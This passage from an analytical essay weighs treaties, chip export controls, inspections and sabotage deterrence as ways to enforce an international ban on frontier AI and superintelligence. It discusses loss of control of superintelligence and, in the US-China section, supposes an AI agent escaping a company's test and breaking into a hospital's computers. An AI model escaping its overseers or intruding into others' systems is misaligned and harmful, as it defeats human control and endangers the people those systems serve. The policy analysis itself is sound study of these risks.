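A more hopeful comparison might be with chemical weapons. Civilian industry uses chemicals everywhere, yet companies accepted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention once its rules protected their trade secrets. If AI were similar, the convention would be an encouraging precedent.

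The dead zone seems more accurate for AI in general, because AI has a wider military role than chemical weapons did. Specialized units handled chemical weapons, but armed forces can use AI for intelligence, logistics, cyberattacks and choosing targets, so an inspector in a military data center might learn about all of these. Governments also doubted how useful chemical weapons were, while the US Defense Department valued Anthropic's models enough to punish the company for limiting their use.

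But a treaty doesn't have to cover AI in general. If it prohibited every training run above a certain amount of compute, whatever the purpose, inspectors would not need to tell military from civilian projects. Frontier training would then resemble CFCs on the first scale. It also needs a large facility, as nerve gas production does. A finished model is more like bacteria, since anyone with a copy can make another. A treaty would therefore have a better chance of limiting training than of controlling models that already exist.

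Secrecy would still be a problem, because inspectors would have to find out what the chips in a data center were doing. Proposals to monitor chips are designed to reduce how much else inspectors would see.

Vaynman and Volpe's evidence also gives reason to treat the prediction about AI with caution. They tested their theory on weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately left out technologies that only support or improve weapons. They describe AI as an enabling technology, so much of it falls outside the cases they studied. Only five of those cases were in the dead zone, and one of them, biological weapons, produced a treaty.

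For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest that governments limit behavior instead of capabilities. States could agree not to use AI to attack power grids, for example, without inspecting each other's models. They acknowledge that governments could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for a cyberattack on a power grid, but not for a superintelligence that nobody can control.

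### What the treaties left legal, and how long they took

Most of these treaties restrict what states may possess, produce, test or use, and place few limits on research. The table also includes two older agreements, one on the use of poison gas and one on nuclear testing. Negotiating time runs from the start of formal talks or the first full draft to the date the treaty opened for signature.

| Treaty | Main limits | Research | Negotiation | Further wait until in force |
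|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war | Legal | Under 2 months | 32 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Legal, including underground tests | 58 months | 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Possession of nuclear weapons by most states | Peaceful research legal; existing nuclear powers may develop weapons | 35 months | 20 months |
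| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development, production and possession | Not expressly limited | 33 months | 35 months |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Production and consumption of CFCs | Legal | 9 months | 15 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Development, production, possession and use | Legal for medical and protective purposes, with small amounts of the most dangerous agents | About 13 years | 51 months |

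Negotiators had practical reasons to leave research alone. Doctors and defense laboratories study the same diseases that a weapons program would, and inspectors can count warheads more easily than they can monitor research. For nuclear weapons, it was enough to control uranium and plutonium, because nobody can build a bomb with knowledge alone. The 1946 plan, which failed, would have gone much further by giving the UN authority control of dangerous research as well as production.

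These treaties are therefore weak precedents for an international ban on all AI research, but better ones for a limit on large training runs. A training run is an experiment, but it also produces a finished system that people can copy and use, so limiting it is closer to limiting uranium enrichment than to banning physics research.

The negotiating times partly support the speed claim. Negotiating the NPT took about as long as passing the 36-month statute in the earlier example, and the treaty took effect 20 months later. The Montreal Protocol took only nine months, but diplomats had already agreed on a general ozone convention in 1985. The treaty with the most detailed inspections took the longest.

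The Partial Test Ban Treaty shows how disputes over inspections can delay an agreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued for almost five years about how to check for underground tests, which are hard to distinguish from earthquakes. In July 1963 they decided to leave underground tests out and agreed on the rest in less than two weeks. All three then continued to develop new weapons through underground testing.

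## How an AI ban could be enforced across borders

The Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded partly because governments could detect most forbidden tests from outside a country's borders. States that wanted to stop frontier AI research everywhere would also need a way to detect it and to deal with countries that refused to join. They could try a treaty, controls on the supply of chips, or threats to sabotage a rival's project.

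### A draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China also paused but nobody else did, they think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that eventually covers every country.

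Articles I to III of the draft would require members to prevent anyone within their borders from building superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Any unauthorized training above the draft's limits would count as an attempt to build it, so inspectors would not have to prove what a model could do or what its developer intended. A technical body would run the system. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would supervise it, and each government could veto its decisions.

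Article IV prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the Article IV limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. For new runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body and use only approved methods. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the data center would both have to agree in writing before training began. Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> would need no permission. The technical body could also exempt work such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

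Under Article V, members would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it to a facility open to inspectors. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Companies could still own their chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Other articles cover tracking newly made chips and checking what registered ones are doing.

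Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but think it necessary, because better training methods would otherwise make the compute limit useless. Members would check for forbidden research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. This approach depends on the small number of people able to do such research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. It is the weakest part of the treaty, because satellites can't detect new ideas. In the United States, the restriction would also raise the same free speech problems as a domestic ban on research.

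Countries that did not join the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, under Article XII, take "Protective Actions" to disrupt the project. Article XI sets up a process for resolving disputes to make such actions less likely.

### Would some countries refuse?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, argue that no government would want to build superintelligence if it understood that doing so would kill its own people. They make this argument in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. If one government still didn't understand, they say, a coalition of major powers could make clear that they would treat the project as a threat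 to their own survival. They accept that stopping the project might require military force as a last resort, and cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

The argument works only if leaders come to share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of ruin. They concede that some country might take the gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of ruin. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. With the payoffs used earlier for two rival countries, a government that believed this figure should stop only if it was at least 90 percent sure that its rival would stop too. A treaty would then need excellent verification. Iran is also an awkward precedent, because bombing inspected sites may damage trust in inspections.

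Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest starting with less demanding steps, such as sharing information, and adding the limits later. But they think delay makes the treaty harder to enforce, because more chips spread around the world every year.

### Controlling the supply of chips

A few countries can restrict other countries' AI research without their consent, because advanced chips depend on very few companies. Nvidia in the United States designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC needs machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of the fast memory in AI chips.

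US export controls reach many of these foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses some of these. In 2020 the US government used the rule to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, although neither company is American. A manufacturer that disobeyed could lose access to equipment it cannot easily replace. The United States still needs help from its allies, particularly the Netherlands, which has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

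The controls have been leaky. Smugglers may have taken hundreds of thousands of chips into China, and Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Singh also cites a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. DePue made the claim in a social media post, so it needs confirmation.

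On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tried to close this gap by requiring exporters to get a license before supplying chips to any data center that would give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

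At the speed MIRI assumes, 750 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 16 days, and the 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the Sanders and Casar bill in about five months. The rule therefore makes the largest Chinese projects harder but is much too loose to enforce a ban. Enforcing one was never its purpose, since the American government wants to stay ahead of China rather than stop AI research.

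Enforcement also depends on officials who may disagree with one another. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four government agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but that the Commerce Department had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

The controls may matter less as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they are trying to build their own supply, but he thinks they are probably "many years behind" (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output support him for now. But in December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, though it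 had not yet produced working chips. Export controls give China a strong reason to finish it. A coalition that wanted to use the chip supply to enforce a ban would therefore have limited time to do so.

### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would most easily notice large data centers, because of their size and power use. The table shows how hard MIRI thinks data centers of different sizes are to find, and how long each would need for a forbidden training run. The times assume, as MIRI does, that each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, which is optimistic.

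| H100 chips | How hard to find | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100 | Hard, and harder still below this size | 4 months | 3 years |
| 16 | Very hard | 2 years | 20 years |

Enforcement is difficult for data centers with around 1,000 chips, which might go unnoticed and could break the draft treaty's limit in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the level they consider dangerous with 2025 training methods, so one such violation might do little harm. It would matter more if methods had improved since.

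Counting the chips that already exist may be harder than tracking new ones, which come from a handful of factories. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by enough to fill 13 data centers of 100,000 chips each. The smuggled chips are probably spread over many sites. China's government could find them more easily than outsiders could, but the United States would have to trust the total China declared.

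After inspectors find a data center, they still need to know whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. For now, they would probably need regular physical access to tell. Engineers could instead build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips, which would reveal less about the owner's other work. Scher and colleagues think this would take two to five years to develop, plus more time to make or refit the chips. They report little progress so far.

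Nobody can observe an algorithmic idea from outside, and small training runs look like ordinary computing. To detect either, a treaty would have to rely on insiders revealing them. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people, and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of revealing it. The chance that it stays secret for two years is 0.995<sup>400</sup>, or about 13 percent. If each person's chance is only 0.01 percent per year, the chance that it stays secret rises to 96 percent. The lower disclosure rate may be more realistic in a dictatorship, as the long secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons program suggests.

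### Deterrence by sabotage

A government might also try to stop a rival's AI project without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

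Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that one that lost control of it could endanger them all. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to succeeding. They might begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks against power stations and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data center. If every government expected this, none would make a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and his coauthors think this situation already exists to some extent. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments state in advance how they would respond, build large data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid mistaken attacks.

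A country could try to enforce a ban by sabotaging AI projects abroad, which requires neither trust nor a world government. The Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, is some evidence that sabotage can delay a program. But Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued to enrich uranium. An AI developer could also keep copies of a partly trained model in several places, so destroying one data center might delay it by only weeks.

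Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND criticized the scheme in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). One difficulty is that nuclear deterrence punishes a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, whereas this scheme calls for attacking research that may or may not be close to superintelligence. A government would have to act on uncertain intelligence against a country that might have nuclear weapons.

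If an attack would certainly stop a rival but has a 5 percent chance of starting a war that would do 1,000 units of harm, its expected harm is 50 units. If the rival's superintelligence would do 100 units of harm, a government should attack only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to be about to build it. If superintelligence would do 1,000 units of harm, the government should attack even if it sees only a 6 percent chance. The governments most afraid of superintelligence would therefore attack on the weakest evidence. Both sides would also have a reason to hide their projects, which would make the evidence worse.

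Supporters can answer that frightened governments will consider sabotage even if nobody writes a theory about it, so clear warnings and some openness are better than silence. This is reasonable, but it makes inspections more important. Although MIRI's draft treaty also allows force as a last resort, a treaty would first define the forbidden work and give the accused country a chance to show that it was not doing it.

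### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have started to discuss AI risks, but nothing they have announced would limit research. On September 25, 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, pointed out that the announcement did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would trigger its use, or what each side would disclose.

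A channel like this could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident. But Washington would have to know about the accident first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Congress has not passed such a rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow.

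President Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The agreement resembles what Vaynman and Volpe suggest for technologies that are hard to inspect, because it limits behavior instead of capabilities.

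Trump's position is unclear. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump said he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but Trump has also said that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Bessent says the United States must stay ahead. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* that China officially wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

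The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, but it is unclear whether it took place. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as uncertain. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises China's government on AI strategy, rejected the American executives' calls for a slowdown and said that "development is paramount". But he would accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals, which partly overlaps with Amodei's call for limits on AI that improves itself. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

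### Bostrom's argument for stronger global governance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general reason to think that treaties like these may not be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

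He asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make an atomic bomb from ordinary materials. If only one person in a million wanted to use one, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 of them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If people keep inventing, they may eventually find a technology that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely under present conditions.
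2. Under those conditions, governments cannot prevent every individual from doing something forbidden, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and at least a few people would use a destructive technology.
3. Stopping all dangerous inventions or changing everyone's motives is unrealistic.
4. Therefore, if such a technology exists, reliable protection would require much stronger policing, much stronger global governance, or both.

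In the most extreme version, everyone would wear a device that recorded their surroundings, and officials would step in if software detected something suspicious. Bostrom claims that a civilization might need such a system to survive, and that this is a reason to consider developing the ability to build one, but he does not recommend building it now.

How hard an AI ban is to enforce depends largely on how much computing power it takes to build a dangerous system. If it takes a large data center, governments have to restrain only one another and their companies, not ordinary people. But if training efficiency improved threefold every year for ten years, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would need about 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which a single H100 chip could perform in about five hours. Enforcing a ban would then mean monitoring anyone with a good computer. Efficiency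 gains may well slow down or help small computers less than this example assumes, but Scher and colleagues give the possibility of such gains as a main reason to restrict research early.

Critics of such arguments fear that a world government could do more harm than the danger it was meant to prevent. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that dictatorships have often ended because of pressure from freer countries, or because their leaders could see those countries doing better. A world government would have no such rivals, so if it became a dictatorship, it could last indefinitely. Caplan guessed that the overall chance of a worldwide totalitarian government lasting at least a thousand years was 5 percent, but 25 percent if the world came under a single government, and only 0.1 percent if the number of countries did not fall. Someone who accepted these guesses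 and considered permanent tyranny as bad as extinction should want a world government only if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points.

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already ban dangerous technologies, and that treaties on nuclear weapons did not lead to totalitarianism. They want the ban on building superintelligence to apply to governments as well. Scher and colleagues add that continuing on the current path carries the greater danger of tyranny, because a small group, perhaps fewer than ten people, could control an obedient superintelligence and have more power than any government in history.

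These replies are a strong answer to the claim that a treaty would amount to a world government. Members would remain separate countries, so Caplan's lower figure fits their situation better. But MIRI's draft would give officials power to monitor researchers and decide which training methods are lawful, possibly for decades, and China's government already has few limits on how it uses such powers.

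The draft would also make the restrictions hard to lift. The executive council could relax them only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep them in place after the danger had passed, perhaps because it benefited from controlling who may use AI. A fixed end date would reduce this risk, but both governments would then have to agree to renew the treaty, and the one that expected to build superintelligence first might refuse.
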